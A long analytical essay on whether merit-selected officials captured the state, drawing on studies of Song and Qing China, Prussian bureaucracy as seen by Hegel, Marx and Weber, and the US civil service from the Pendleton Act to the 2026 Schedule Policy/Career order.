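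In 1069 Emperor Shenzong began a program, designed by his minister Wang Anshi, to raise revenue and strengthen the army. It threatened landed families. New surveys found 34.7 million acres of land that had escaped tax, more than half of the national total. Families that had been exempt from labor service, including those of officials, now had to pay a tax toward it. State loans to farmers undercut local moneylenders. Sima Guang, the statesman who preferred a fool to a clever man without virtue, was one of the leading opponents. He argued that the world's wealth was fixed, so the state could gain only at the people's expense.

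Wang hypothesizes that officials wanted whatever would best protect their relatives. If the relatives all lived in one area, a local militia and a strong clan could protect them cheaply, and taxes for a national army would mostly benefit other people. If they were scattered across the country, relying on the state made more sense.

To test this, Wang identified 137 politicians who held posts at the vice-ministerial level or above during Shenzong's reign. The written records show where 63 of them stood: 34 consistently supported the reform, 24 consistently opposed it, and 5 supported some policies but not others. He reconstructed their families largely from tomb epitaphs, which listed children and marriages, and measured how close the relatives lived with the index

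C = Σ 1/(1 + d),

where d is the distance in kilometers from the politician to each relative, and the sum runs over all known relatives, including the in-laws of his children. A higher C means a more local family.

The main test covers the 40 politicians with complete data. For each one-standard-deviation increase in C, support for the reform was 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations lower, depending on which other factors Wang controlled for. Most of the politicians' children had probably married before the reform began, so officials are unlikely to have chosen their in-laws to suit their position on it.

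The sample is small, at forty people, and C on its own accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in support. With all the controls included, the estimate is significant only at the loosest conventional level, and in some alternative versions it is not significant even at that level. The politicians left out of the main test were also more likely to support the reform. A relative in the same town adds 1 to C, while one 99 kilometers away adds 0.01, so the index mostly measures how many relatives lived very close by and barely distinguishes a family spread over 200 kilometers from one spread over 1,000.

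If the result is right, family interest led some officials to support a stronger state and others to oppose it, so self-interest did not always work against the ruler. The opponents may also have been sincere. An official whose relatives all lived in one district would have seen local militias at work and might have trusted them more than a distant army. After Shenzong died in 1085, the dowager empress who took power sided with the opponents and gradually abolished the reform.

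### Who controlled entry

The examiners were themselves graduates of earlier examinations. According to Academia Sinica's page on Gu Yanwu's best-known book, *Record of Knowledge Gained Day by Day*, they also began to compile collections of model essays. Because the classics offered a limited number of likely questions, a lucky candidate could pass by memorizing answers. This presumably favored families who could afford the books and years of tutoring.

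But the throne could punish examiners. After the Jiangnan provincial examination of 1657, people circulated plays mocking the examiners for abusing their power. According to Academia Sinica's *Administrative Punishments for the Case of Malpractice in the Jiangnan Provincial Examination*, the emperor made all 112 successful candidates retake the examination in his presence. Fourteen failed, and eight more failed another test the next year. Failing did not prove that they had cheated, since an honest candidate could also perform badly in front of the emperor. The throne also executed the chief examiner and his deputy.

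The emperor also decided how many candidates could pass. Some provinces had much higher acceptance rates than others until a reform in 1712 evened them out. Xue and Zhang (2023), in *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Affirmative Action*, report that more candidates from underrepresented provinces passed after the reform. A self-governing body of graduates would have had little reason to adopt this rule, at least in the provinces that lost places.

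Historians disagree about how open the system was to outsiders. In *The Ladder of Success in Imperial China* (1962), Ho Ping-ti found that a little over 40 percent of the Ming and Qing men he studied who had earned the highest degree had no father, grandfather or great-grandfather who had held office or a higher degree. Benjamin Elman replied in 1991 that this count missed uncles, in-laws and wealthy clans who could pay for a boy's education. He also argued that learning classical Chinese took so many years that most peasants and artisans had no real chance. In his view the examinations mainly reproduced the existing elite. *Noble No More*, by Chen, Fan and Huang, cites 2021 work by Jiang and Kung as evidence that the examinations did provide mobility between classes.

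Part of this dispute comes from asking different questions, so Ho's figures can be correct even if family advantage was enormous. If established families made up 2 percent of the population and produced 58 percent of the top graduates, outsiders would hold the other 42 percent of top degrees, a large share of newcomers for any ruling class. Yet a boy from an established family would be nearly 70 times as likely to earn a top degree as a boy from any other family.

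The examination system looks open compared with what came before it. Until the Sui dynasty (581–618) introduced the examinations, officials ranked candidates largely by family, and aristocratic clans dominated the high posts. Chen and colleagues report that commoners made up about a third of chief ministers in the early Song and more than four-fifths by the end of the dynasty. But a "commoner" in this sense could still come from a wealthy family, and Wang describes all 137 of the senior Song politicians he studied as members of landowning elite families.

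Many men gained their positions without passing an examination. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers held nearly 30 percent of government positions in the Qing. The throne sold these positions to raise money, so they were not a privilege that graduates had won for themselves. The Yongzheng emperor's 1724 edict against baolan blamed students of the Imperial College as well as licentiates, and many of the students, like Gu, had bought their places. Some of the worst abuses may therefore have been committed by men whom no examination had selected, which complicates the case against selecting officials for competence.

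### What happened when the examinations ended

*The Making of Bad Gentry* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents evidence that the Qing government's abolition of the examinations in 1905 harmed local government. If the examinations had created a self-serving gentry, abolition might have been expected to improve local government, or at least not harm it.

Before the abolition of the examinations, local elites collected surtaxes that paid for local public goods. They had opportunities to steal, but the state supervised them, and a man caught in corruption could lose his right to compete for a higher degree. Hao and colleagues argue that this gave ambitious men a reason to behave, which abolition removed. Misconduct should then have increased most in prefectures where candidates had had the best chance of advancement. Using protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911 as a sign of bad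 government, they find that these prefectures had more protests after abolition.

Earlier attempts to control baolan relied on the same threat. In 1723 a censor, Yu Guobi, proposed suspending licentiates' degree status, which protected them from the magistrate, until they had paid their taxes in full.

Protests are an indirect measure of misconduct, however. People may protest more because taxes have gone up, or because they have become readier to complain. Bai and Jia found in 2016 that prefectures with larger examination quotas also produced more revolutionaries after abolition, so unrest in those places may have had several causes. Still, the comparison between prefectures makes it hard to attribute the increase entirely to national events, and it is evidence that hope of promotion had kept some of the gentry honest. That hope would have had less influence on older licentiates who had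 given up on passing, and on those Gu described, who had only wanted the tax exemption.

### Whether the examinations made emperors too strong

Chen and colleagues make a different objection, that the examinations left officials too weak. The old aristocrats had their own land, followers and clans, so an emperor who attacked one risked a fight. Examination graduates had far fewer such resources, and more graduates were always waiting for posts.

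In the model, r is the bargaining power officials have apart from their posts. When r is above a threshold, resistance would do the emperor too much harm, so he purges no one. Below it, he tries to purge everyone, and only those who resist successfully survive. A fairly small loss of independent power can therefore make officials much less safe if it takes r below the threshold.

Chen and colleagues tested this with the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644, taken from the official dynastic histories. About 16 percent were demoted or dismissed before the examinations began, and 42 percent afterward. Since much else changed over those centuries, they also compared local administrators, who were more often commoners who had come in through the examinations, with officials in the central ministries, who tended to have better connections. The two groups had faced similar risks before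 the examinations, but afterward the risk rose by about 15 percentage points more for the local administrators.

The result held when Chen and colleagues excluded ordinary punishments for wrongdoing, which suggests that better discipline was not the whole explanation. But governing a county or province may have become more dangerous for other reasons, such as heavier demands for revenue, in which case it would be wrong to attribute the difference to the examinations. Chen and colleagues also note that emperors from the Sui to the Qing reigned for 18 years on average, compared with less than seven in one earlier dynasty and about four in another. Those two dynasties were unusually unstable, so the contrast exaggerates the change.

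Chinese officials were often at the emperor's mercy at court, which is hard to square with the idea that competent officials took over the state. Meanwhile, their relatives at home were avoiding labor service. These two facts may be connected, because an official who could lose his post at any time had good reason to put his money into land and his sons' education, which might support the family after he was gone.

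## Prussian officials and the theories of Hegel, Marx and Weber

A Chinese official lived largely on fees that the law did not recognize, and the emperor could ruin him at any time. By the early nineteenth century, officials in the north German kingdom of Prussia were much safer, because they drew regular salaries and the law protected the higher ranks from arbitrary dismissal. Prussia therefore offers some evidence about what able officials do once they no longer have to fear poverty or the king.

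### Examinations and tenure

In the early seventeenth century the Junkers, the region's landed nobles, shared power with their ruler and controlled much of his money. The Thirty Years' War (1618–1648) weakened them. Frederick William, the Great Elector, then built up an army and a corps of officials, some of them commoners, who answered to him. In exchange, he let the nobles tighten their hold over the peasants on their estates. In 1770 Frederick William's great-grandson, Frederick the Great, set up a commission to examine candidates for the higher administrative posts.

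Proven ability did not protect Prussian officials from the king. In the 1770s a miller named Christian Arnold stopped paying his rent, saying that a nobleman's new carp pond upstream took his water. The courts ruled against him. Frederick suspected the judges of siding with a nobleman, so in 1779 he overturned the ruling and jailed several of them. The next king cleared their names.

The General Law Code of 1794 gave higher civil servants tenure for life. Officials drafted the code and gained from it, which makes capture plausible. But the public gained from tenure too, because a judge who can go to prison for an unwelcome verdict cannot apply the law impartially. Tenure by itself therefore does not count as capture.

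### Rosenberg's account and its critics

The best-known case against the Prussian officials comes from Hans Rosenberg, a German historian whom the Nazi takeover drove into exile. His *Bureaucracy, Aristocracy, and Autocracy* appeared in 1958. Hagen (1991), in *Descent of the Sonderweg*, sets out its argument and criticizes it at length. (*Sonderweg*, or "special path", is the idea that German history took a separate course that ended in Nazism.)

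According to Rosenberg, nobles entrenched in the older law courts at first fought the king's new officials. But the nobles wanted the prestige and profit of high office, and the officials wanted the social rank that came with land and a title. During Frederick the Great's reign (1740–1786) the two groups merged, as nobles took government posts and successful commoners married into the nobility or received titles. Rosenberg thought the king's real power declined gradually after 1750. In support, he cited Christian Jacob Kraus, a liberal professor in Königsberg, who in 1799 called the Prussian state a "thinly veiled aristocracy" that ruled openly as a bureaucracy.

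In Rosenberg's view, the officials finally escaped royal control during the reforms of 1807–1820, which followed Prussia's defeat by Napoleon. By then they had life tenure, and at university they had absorbed the ideal of *Bildung*, or self-cultivation through learning, which gave them a justification for trusting their own judgment over the king's. To secure this independence, they made large concessions to the landowners. The reformers freed the peasants from bondage, for example, but an edict of 1811 required many of them to give up a third or a half of their land to the landlord in return for full ownership of the rest. Nobles also dominated the new representative bodies. Rosenberg called the result "bureaucratic absolutism".

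If he was right, these officials had become a self-governing corps that decided how the country was run and shared the benefits with one class. That gave them more power than capturing a revenue stream would have.

Many of Rosenberg's early critics were arguing about the causes of Nazism. The historian Gerhard Oestreich thought that industrialization and nationalism had done much more to bring it about than anything in the eighteenth century. Hagen's own objections matter more here, because Rosenberg could be wrong about Nazism and still be right about the officials. Hagen argues that Rosenberg exaggerated how aristocratic the high officials were, and that he played down or ignored policies that hurt the nobles, such as Frederick's judicial reforms and a state program to arbitrate the rents that peasants owed their lords. Rosenberg also treated the officials as a bloc, although they were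 split into factions with different political ideas. Later historians of the reform era have described the officials as far more independent of the nobility than he did, and have given them more credit for modernizing the country.

Historians also disagree about the bargain between the crown and the Junkers. Rosenberg held that the Junkers lost their political privileges to the crown and later regained them in substance. Sterkhov (2017), in *The Monarchy and the Nobility in Eighteenth-Century Prussia*, argues that the Junkers never lost their representative rights, and that a compromise with the crown does not fully explain their leading position.

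These objections weaken the claim that officials governed on the Junkers' behalf more than the claim that officials had gained a great deal of power for themselves. Hagen finds Rosenberg one-sided on the second claim too, but he does not deny that the reform era left the bureaucracy ruling, and he says explicitly that he is not exonerating the Junkers.

### Hegel's universal class

Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel taught philosophy in Berlin, on a state salary, from 1818. Hegel's *Philosophy of Right* (1821) contains the most ambitious defense of officials that anyone had yet written. Farmers and business people, in his scheme, mainly look after their own livelihoods. Civil servants form the "universal class", because their work is the interest of the whole community. His argument that they will actually pursue that interest runs roughly as follows:

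1. A public office is not private property, so nobody may buy or inherit one.
2. Candidates should get office by proving their knowledge and ability. The state then gets the people it needs, and every citizen has a chance to join.
3. Private means or a state salary should free officials from want, which removes the temptation to make money at the expense of their duties.
4. Education, and daily work on the affairs of a large state, accustom officials to taking a general view. Family ties and personal grudges lose their force.
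5. Officials therefore find their own satisfaction in working for the public.

Hegel admitted that no test can rank candidates exactly, since the work does not call for genius and many people could do it, so he left the final choice to the king. Officials were to keep their posts only as long as they did their duty, and he thought that one who stayed in office merely to earn a living had no real right to it. He also wanted the state to protect officials from the people they had to disappoint. For example, a tax assessor who fears a local landowner may not assess his taxes fairly.

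The argument is weakest between the third premise and the conclusion. A salary removes one reason to cheat the public without giving officials a reason to serve it. A well-paid official may still want a higher rank, a quieter life or a post for his son. The fourth premise has to fill this gap, but Hegel supports it with little more than the assertion that selfish interests "automatically disappear" in people busy with a great state's important questions.

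Hegel did not rely on that assertion alone. He wanted officials to answer to their superiors and ultimately to the king, but he saw that supervision from above does not reach far enough to control how an official treats the person in front of him. For a check from below, he relied on what he called Corporations, the legally recognized associations of trades, professions and towns that ran their own affairs and could stand up to an official. Without pressure from both directions, he warned, the educated middle class might become an isolated aristocracy and use its skill as a means to "an arbitrary tyranny". He recalled that lawyers had once done this by burying the law in pedantry and a foreign language.

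Hegel conceded that officials might form a clique against both their superiors and their inferiors. He wrote that in an imperfectly developed state the king would then be justified in stepping in, as Frederick had done for Arnold the miller. The example was unfortunate, because Frederick knew less about the case than the judges he jailed, and his successor decided that Frederick had been wrong. To break up a clique, a ruler has to know which officials belong to it, and he usually learns this from other officials.

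### Marx's reply

In 1843, soon after Prussian censors forced the closure of the newspaper he edited, Karl Marx worked through Hegel's text paragraph by paragraph. In his *Critique of Hegel's Philosophy of Right*, he complained that most of the paragraphs on officials could have come word for word from the Prussian law code. Hegel, he wrote, had described the bureaucracy partly as it was and partly as it saw itself.

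Marx accepted that officials identify their own interest with the state's, but he thought this changed the state's purpose. For the individual official, he wrote, that purpose becomes a private one, "a pursuit of higher posts, the building of a career". Such an official can serve himself without stealing, by working hard at whatever his superiors reward, which may be a tidy report rather than a well-run district.

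This is why he objected to the safeguard from above. He argued that a hierarchy punishes an official who offends against it or goes further than it requires, but protects one who does wrong on its behalf. It would punish a clerk for pocketing a fee, but not for enforcing an unjust rule to the letter.

Superiors also have trouble learning what is going on. Those at the top trust the lower ranks to understand the particulars, and the lower ranks trust the top to understand the general interest, and so, in Marx's words, "they deceive one another". He may have been thinking of a case he had recently written about. In January 1843 his newspaper defended the wine growers of the Moselle valley, who said they were facing ruin. He argued there that when such complaints reached the government, it asked the officials who had been running the district, and they had every reason to think they had run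 it well.

In the *Critique*, Marx was just as scornful of Hegel's other premises. He called the examination a "masonic rite" that turned ordinary knowledge into privileged knowledge. He thought the chance to join the civil service did not reconcile citizens with it, any more than a Catholic's chance to become a priest abolishes the difference between clergy and laity. Against Hegel's premise about the size of the state, he objected that Russia was enormous and its officials were no less arbitrary. He also doubted that a good education would survive years of mechanical office work on which the official's income depended.

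Marx showed that Hegel's conclusion does not follow from his premises, but the *Critique* gives almost no evidence about how Prussian officials behaved. Ambition can also benefit the public. If the people who control promotion reward good work, an ambitious official will do good work, so much depends on who controls promotion and what they can observe. Marx did not explore this. He wanted to abolish the bureaucracy by making the general interest really the interest of each person, but he did not explain who would then do its work, such as assessing taxes.

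### Weber's model of a modern bureaucracy

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard description of the kind of organization that Prussia had pioneered. His description is an "ideal type", a simplified model to compare with real cases, and "ideal" does not imply approval. In *Weberian Bureaucracy*, Sager and Rosser (2021) summarize its core as a professional, meritocratic and disciplined hierarchy that follows rules and treats people impersonally.

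Weber's *Economy and Society* (1922), which his widow published after his death, gives a fuller account. In it, general rules fix what each official may decide, and citizens can appeal a decision to the next office up. Officials keep written files of their business and separate the office's money from their own. They have expert training, often certified by examination, and they work full time. A superior appoints them, normally for life. They receive a fixed salary based on rank, and perhaps length of service, followed by a pension, and they expect to move up through a series of posts. Weber thought this arrangement technically superior to every alternative because, like a machine compared with hand production, it was faster, more precise and more predictable.

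The model helps explain why Prussia's problems differed from China's. Weber used "prebend" for an office whose holder lives off revenue attached to it. In one version, the official hands over a fixed sum and keeps whatever else he collects, much as a Qing magistrate did with his tax quota. Weber classed China as a bureaucracy with strong prebendal elements. He observed that when a ruler's payments in kind become irregular, officials go directly to the taxpayers, with or without permission. A fixed money salary breaks the link between what an official earns and what he can extract from the public, but a state can pay one only if it has a steady flow of taxes.

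Weber thought salaried officials were still self-interested. The average official, he wrote, wants firmer protection against dismissal and automatic promotion based on seniority or examination grades. These wishes tend to turn offices back into prebends, reserved for people with the right certificates. Voters may accept this, Weber added, because they see any limit on a superior's arbitrary power over his staff as a limit on authority in general. These arrangements make it harder for the state to put the best person in each post.

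Weber also noted that in Germany in his day the government could remove an administrative official far more easily than a judge. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenberg's claim that the corps had made itself untouchable a century earlier. But Weber thought officials did not suffer much from depending on the government, since they preferred to depend on their social equals rather than the people they governed.

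### The expert and the dilettante

Weber worried more about power. He wrote that the political master of a trained bureaucracy is always in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert", whether that master is a king, an elected president, a parliament or a whole people voting in referendums.

One of Weber's examples was Frederick the Great, who repeatedly ordered the abolition of serfdom in Prussia. According to Weber, officials simply ignored the orders as the passing ideas of an amateur. The example is less clear than Weber made it sound. Expertise may have helped the officials to stall, but landowners also had a strong interest in keeping their serfs. When Frederick ordered abolition in Pomerania in 1763, the nobles there protested and he gave way.

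Officials add to their advantage by keeping secrets. Weber accepted that diplomats and generals need some secrecy, but he thought officials extended it far beyond those cases, purely to protect their power, and defended few things as fanatically as the "office secret". They could also appeal to "reasons of state", a phrase vague enough to cover almost anything. In doubtful cases, he wrote, officials interpreted it to suit the bureaucracy's own interest in power.

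Weber did not conclude that officials always rule. He pointed out that being indispensable did not make them powerful, since slaves had been indispensable to slave economies. Officials would also work for whoever was in charge. When Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had dominated German politics for decades, resigned in 1890, he was surprised to see the ministers he had trained to obey him carry on as if nothing had happened. But any new leader still depended on officials to find out what needed doing and whether it had been done.

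Weber (1918), in *Parlament und Regierung im neugeordneten Deutschland* ("Parliament and Government in Germany"), applied this argument to his own country in the last year of the First World War. The introduction to *Eugen Richter and Max Weber on Bismarck's Legacy* summarizes his charge that Bismarck crippled parliament and let a suffocating bureaucracy grow. Weber thought that after 1890 career officials filled posts that needed politicians. In his view, a good official carries out an order he disagrees with as if he believed in it, while a political leader has to fight for a policy in public and resign if he cannot pursue it. Germany had plenty of people trained as officials, and with them in political posts, he argued, nobody took responsibility for where the country was going.

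Weber thought German officials had governed badly once they had no politician above them. Theft was hardly a factor, as he rated these officials the best in the world for integrity and conscientiousness.

Weber's remedy was to let parliament find things out for itself. He distinguished officials' technical training from their official information, the facts about particular cases that they learn through their work. Parliament can match the training by hiring or summoning other experts, but it can match the information only if it can get the facts without the officials' consent. The Reichstag, the national parliament, had no right to do this, so Weber proposed inquiries in which a committee could demand files, inspect sites and question officials under oath. He did not expect constant investigations, because officials who knew that a committee could open the files would usually give an honest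 account before it had to. He also wanted a minority of members to be able to start an inquiry, because a majority that supports the government has little wish to embarrass it. The constitution of 1919 gave that right to one-fifth of the Reichstag's members.

Officials who expect an inquiry can leave awkward matters out of the files, and politicians can use one to hurt their rivals. But an inquiry directly addresses officials' information advantage, which neither a better examination nor a higher salary does. Economists such as Niskanen later built formal models of that advantage.

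### Which of Hegel's premises the record supports

Prussia best supports the premise about salaries. Regular pay, separate accounts and supervision seem to have led its officials to steal much less than their Chinese counterparts. Even Rosenberg, who accused the Junkers of taking bribes and diverting public money in earlier times, praised the reforms of Frederick's justice minister, Samuel von Cocceji, for helping to make the courts honest and quick. But most of the evidence is testimony from people who admired the service, and nobody has produced a figure for Prussia like those historians have attempted for the Qing.

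Examinations brought able commoners into government. Hegel promised every citizen the chance to join the civil service, but in practice this chance was limited to those who could afford university and then, in the nineteenth century, several years of unpaid training. Weber listed costly training among the reasons officials tend to come from privileged families.

The claim that officials find their satisfaction in the general interest has the least support. Some reformers probably did believe they were serving the whole country, and their policies sometimes hurt the nobles. But the peasants who gave up land for their freedom could reasonably have doubted that the reforms served the general interest. The officials' belief that they stood above private interests and represented everyone also gave them a reason to resist control, because they saw little need for anyone to check them.

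Prussia never properly tested Hegel's full design, however, because it largely lacked the checks from below that he thought would keep officials honest. A reform of 1808 gave the towns more self-government, but two years later the reformers opened the trades to competition, which took away much of the guilds' power. The country had no elected national parliament until the revolution of 1848. Rosenberg blamed the bureaucracy, arguing that it had "prevented the imposition of legal and political checks from below".

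## The United States civil service after the Pendleton Act

The United States had elected politicians before it had tenured officials, whereas Prussian officials had tenure for life decades before their country had an elected national parliament. For much of the nineteenth century, American politicians gave federal jobs to their supporters, who lost them when the other party won. Congress began to replace this system with examinations in 1883, but it did not give the new officials tenure. Federal officials gained job protection later, partly by lobbying for it, and in 2026 the Trump administration took much of it away from several thousand of them.

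### Patronage and the 1883 act

Under the patronage system, a federal job was a reward for helping the winning party. A member of Congress or a local party boss recommended a supporter, and the president or a department head appointed him. In return, the employee campaigned for the party and paid it an "assessment", usually a few percent of his salary. He could lose his job if he refused or if his party lost the White House, even if he had done his work well.

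Patronage was easier to run when the government was small. The government had fewer than 5,000 employees in 1816, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Celebrating 143 years of the merit-based civil service*, but over 50,000 in 1871 and over 100,000 a decade later. Thomas Jenckes, a congressman from Rhode Island, introduced the first reform bill in 1865, but it did not pass. In July 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republicans owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield. Garfield's successor, Chester Arthur, had once run the New York customs house, one of the country's richest sources of patronage. He signed the Pendleton Act in January 1883.

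The act required competitive examinations for the posts it covered and created a three-member Civil Service Commission, with no more than two members from the same party, to oversee the testing. Officials could no longer dismiss a covered employee for refusing to give the party money or services. In other respects, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), these employees still served at the president's pleasure and had no right of appeal. The reformers deliberately left removals alone, reasoning that a politician has little to gain from firing a competent clerk if he can't give the job to a friend. The act therefore introduced selection by examination without the secure tenure in Weber's model.

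At first the act applied to clerks in the Washington departments and to customs districts and post offices with at least 50 employees. Government Executive (2022), citing a book on Theodore Roosevelt by Richard White, puts the coverage at 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees, about one in ten. The government was growing so fast that the number of patronage jobs rose from 118,000 in 1883 to 150,000 in 1901, even as the number of merit-system jobs passed 100,000.

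### How departing presidents protected their appointees

The act let presidents extend its coverage by order, and several did so shortly before leaving office. Grover Cleveland, a Democrat, lost the election of November 1888. In January 1889 he extended coverage to the Railway Mail Service, whose roughly 5,000 clerks sorted letters on moving trains. His Republican successor, Benjamin Harrison, delayed the change by several weeks and used the time to replace many of the Democratic clerks. Harrison lost the 1892 election and in January 1893 extended the system to every post office with free home delivery. Cleveland, back in office, added roughly 30,000 more posts in 1896, his last full year.

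People already in posts newly covered by the civil service rules generally kept them without taking an examination. A president could therefore fill an office with party workers, then extend the rules to it so that the next president could not easily replace them with his own. Critics called this "blanketing in". Presidents could partly reverse it, as William McKinley did when he removed several thousand posts from the system in 1899, but coverage kept growing over the long run.

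The employees benefited, but presidents extended civil service protection to them for their own political reasons, so the growth of the protected service is weak evidence that officeholders captured the system. Because protection went to people already in their jobs, many of the first protected officials had not been selected for competence.

### Employees as an organized interest

The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap argue in *The Federal Civil Service System and the Problem of Bureaucracy* (1994) that politicians gave up patronage because it no longer benefited them. As the workforce grew, neither the president nor Congress could monitor thousands of employees whose first loyalty was to a local boss, yet voters blamed both for bad service. Examinations weakened the bosses' influence. But employees who no longer owed their jobs to a politician could organize on their own behalf,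 and postal workers lived and voted in every congressional district. If the president refused employees something, they could also appeal to Congress, which was usually glad to have more say over the executive branch.

In 1902 Roosevelt barred federal employees from seeking higher pay from Congress except through the heads of their departments, and made dismissal the penalty. His successor, William Howard Taft, went further and forbade them to answer requests for information from Congress without permission. The postal unions campaigned against these "gag orders", and Congress overrode them in the Lloyd–La Follette Act of 1912.

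The 1912 act guaranteed employees the right to petition Congress and let postal workers join unions that did not strike. It also allowed removal only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of [the] service", and required managers to give employees written reasons and a chance to reply. It did not require a hearing, and the agency alone still decided the case.

The public also benefited from this. Railway mail clerks, for example, rode in old wooden cars that could splinter in a collision, and they were better placed than the postmaster general to tell Congress about it. A legislature that hears only from department heads is as poorly informed as Weber's Reichstag. Requiring written reasons also made political firings harder to disguise. The Civil Service Commission said at the time that the law was meant to prevent removals on secret charges.

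Before 1920 most federal employees had no pension, so old clerks kept working, and supervisors were reluctant to dismiss them with nothing to live on. The Civil Service Retirement Act of 1920 made most employees retire at 70, and some postal workers earlier. Those with at least 15 years of service received a modest annuity of $180 to $720 a year, toward which employees paid 2.5 percent of their salaries. Employees had lobbied hard for the law, but it also let agencies replace people who could no longer do the work.

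Congress had fixed the basic salaries of Washington clerks in the 1850s and, apart from temporary bonuses around the First World War, had barely changed them by the early 1920s. By then, two people doing the same work in different departments could earn very different amounts. The Classification Act of 1923 sorted jobs into grades according to their duties, attached a salary range to each grade, and adopted the principle of equal pay for equal work regardless of sex. This made favoritism harder and let Congress compare departments' payrolls, but it also gave managers less room to pay a good employee more than a mediocre one in the same grade. Weber's account of the average official suggests that officials would have welcomed the direction of these laws.

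Employees still could not appeal a dismissal outside their own agency. Congress gave veterans that right first, in 1944, apparently because it feared that agencies would hire veterans as the law required and then find pretexts to fire them. In 1948 it made the appeal decisions binding on agencies. Other employees did not get full outside review until the 1970s. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 set up the present system, in which most employees appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

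The strongest argument for capture is that employees organized, repeatedly lobbied Congress, and won rules that made them harder to dismiss and their pay harder to vary. Johnson and Libecap think this was possible because the president and Congress were competing for control of the agencies, and neither trusted the other with more power over staff. But capture also requires that the rules favor officials over the public. The 1920 and 1923 acts don't clearly do so, because both fixed real defects in how the government ran. Strong appeal rights are a more likely example of capture, although veterans' politics and the courts contributed as much to them as the employees' unions did.

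### What the reform did for customs and the mail

Two pairs of economists have measured what the Pendleton Act did for government work, and they reached different answers.

Moreira and Pérez (2024), in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, studied the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue when the act passed. Under the 50-employee rule, eleven large customs districts had to use examinations from 1883, while the smaller ones did not. Moreira and Pérez digitized personnel and financial records to compare how the two groups changed. In the posts that required an examination, new employees had better professional backgrounds and turnover fell, but the districts did not become significantly more cost-effective at collecting revenue.

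Moreira and Pérez give two reasons. First, some posts within the large districts, including those with the lowest salaries, were exempt from the examination, and the districts responded by hiring more people into exempt posts. This distorted their staffing and kept some jobs available for patronage. Second, politicians continued to appoint the top managers. Moreira and Pérez find suggestive evidence that these managers affected performance, so leaving them out of the reform may have been a missed opportunity.

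Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, found clearer benefits in the post office between 1875 and 1901. The reform reached the 23 largest city post offices in 1883 and those with free home delivery in 1893, so Aneja and Xu could compare offices before and after the reform with others it had not yet reached. A 2023 draft by Aneja and Xu used records from more than 2,300 cities. Reformed offices made fewer delivery errors and got more work out of each employee. The gains were largest in election years, when unreformed offices tended to lose staff and the reform kept turnover down.

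The second wave was Harrison's order of January 1893, which he issued after losing the election. His motives may have been partisan, but mail delivery improved anyway. Most of the employees he protected had not taken the examination, so much of the early benefit in those cities probably came from letting people stay in their jobs long enough to get good at them.

Turnover also fell in the customs service, but without the measurable benefit seen in the postal service. Political managers can't fully explain the difference, because presidents also went on choosing the postmasters of the larger cities. The two services also did different work. A letter carrier who has walked the same route for five years makes fewer mistakes, and those mistakes are counted directly in the postal figures. The cost of collecting a dollar of customs revenue depends partly on tariff rates and the volume of trade,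 which clerks don't control. Customs appraisers also had to be honest as well as skilled, since importers gained from low valuations, and the examination did not test honesty.

The customs study also had less data, with only eleven reformed districts, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. It found no gain large enough to detect, which doesn't prove that examinations failed. Hiring into exempt posts probably also weakened the examinations' effect. The two studies support merit selection where it covered most of the staff and experience mattered, and neither found that protected employees performed worse. But both cover a period when employees had little protection against dismissal for nonpolitical reasons, so they can't show whether the appeal rights of the 1970s were good for the public.

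### Schedule Policy/Career

The dispute over those appeal rights intensified under Donald Trump. In October 2020 he created "Schedule F", a category for career employees who influence policy, which would have let agencies fire them without the usual procedures. Joe Biden revoked it in January 2021, before any agency had moved anyone into it. Trump restored it under the name Schedule Policy/Career on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and OPM issued the final rule in February 2026.

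Agencies must still fill these jobs on merit, using the same competitive procedures as before where those applied. But the employees serve at will. They lose the advance notice and other procedures that normally come before a dismissal, and the right to appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The order governing the schedule requires them to carry out the president's policies faithfully and to the best of their ability, but not to support him personally or politically.

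On June 3, 2026, Trump signed an order that moved about 8,000 employees into Schedule Policy/Career, far fewer than the 50,000 OPM had estimated. The law professor Nick Bednar, who opposes the policy, analyzed the order's 229-page appendix in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (2026). The appendix lists more than 4,800 positions, 97 percent of them at or above GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale. The Office of Management and Budget, which has 518 employees, contributed 137 positions, while the Department of Agriculture, which has more than 74,000, contributed 81. Many of the jobs involve supervision, but Bednar also found procurement and personnel staff, and epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He could not tell what policy, if any, some of the scientists influence.

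#### The case that career staff resist elected leaders

OPM gives two main reasons for the change. The first is that agencies can't get rid of bad employees. In surveys by the Merit Systems Protection Board, only 41 percent of supervisors were confident they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and 26 percent for poor performance. The Department of Health and Human Services, with about 90,000 employees, dismissed five tenured career employees for poor performance in fiscal year 2022, four in 2023 and seven in 2024. Some poor performers presumably resign or transfer before anyone dismisses them, but it's hard to believe this accounts for all the rest.

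OPM also cites an outside investigation of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Investigators documented widespread sexual misconduct, some of it by senior executives, and found that managers afraid of lawsuits had moved offenders to other jobs instead of firing them. Of the evidence in the rule, this comes closest to showing that job protection served officials at others' expense. Critics replied that the investigators had named ten root causes, and that better training and firmer managers could address many of them under existing law.

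The second ground is resistance to the president's policies. The Department of Education told OPM that during Trump's first term, career employees would not help constructively with important regulations, including those on sex discrimination in schools, so political appointees had to draft most of the text. A former employee of the National Labor Relations Board boasted in an email of the staff's "brave resistance" to the general counsel whom Trump had appointed. OPM also cites a 1988 study by the political scientist B. Dan Wood, who found that Environmental Protection Agency staff kept up enforcement of clean air rules when the Reagan administration wanted less of it.

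Some of this evidence is weaker than OPM suggests. Several of its examples are remarks about what employees planned to do, and the agencies that complained of resistance report to Trump's appointees. A commenter cited Marissa Golden's research on the Reagan years as evidence that career staff generally follow the president's agenda, though Golden also described leaks to the press. OPM agrees that most employees do their jobs faithfully but argues that a significant minority do not. It does not say how large that minority is, and it adds that it would defer to the president's judgment even if the evidence had not persuaded it.

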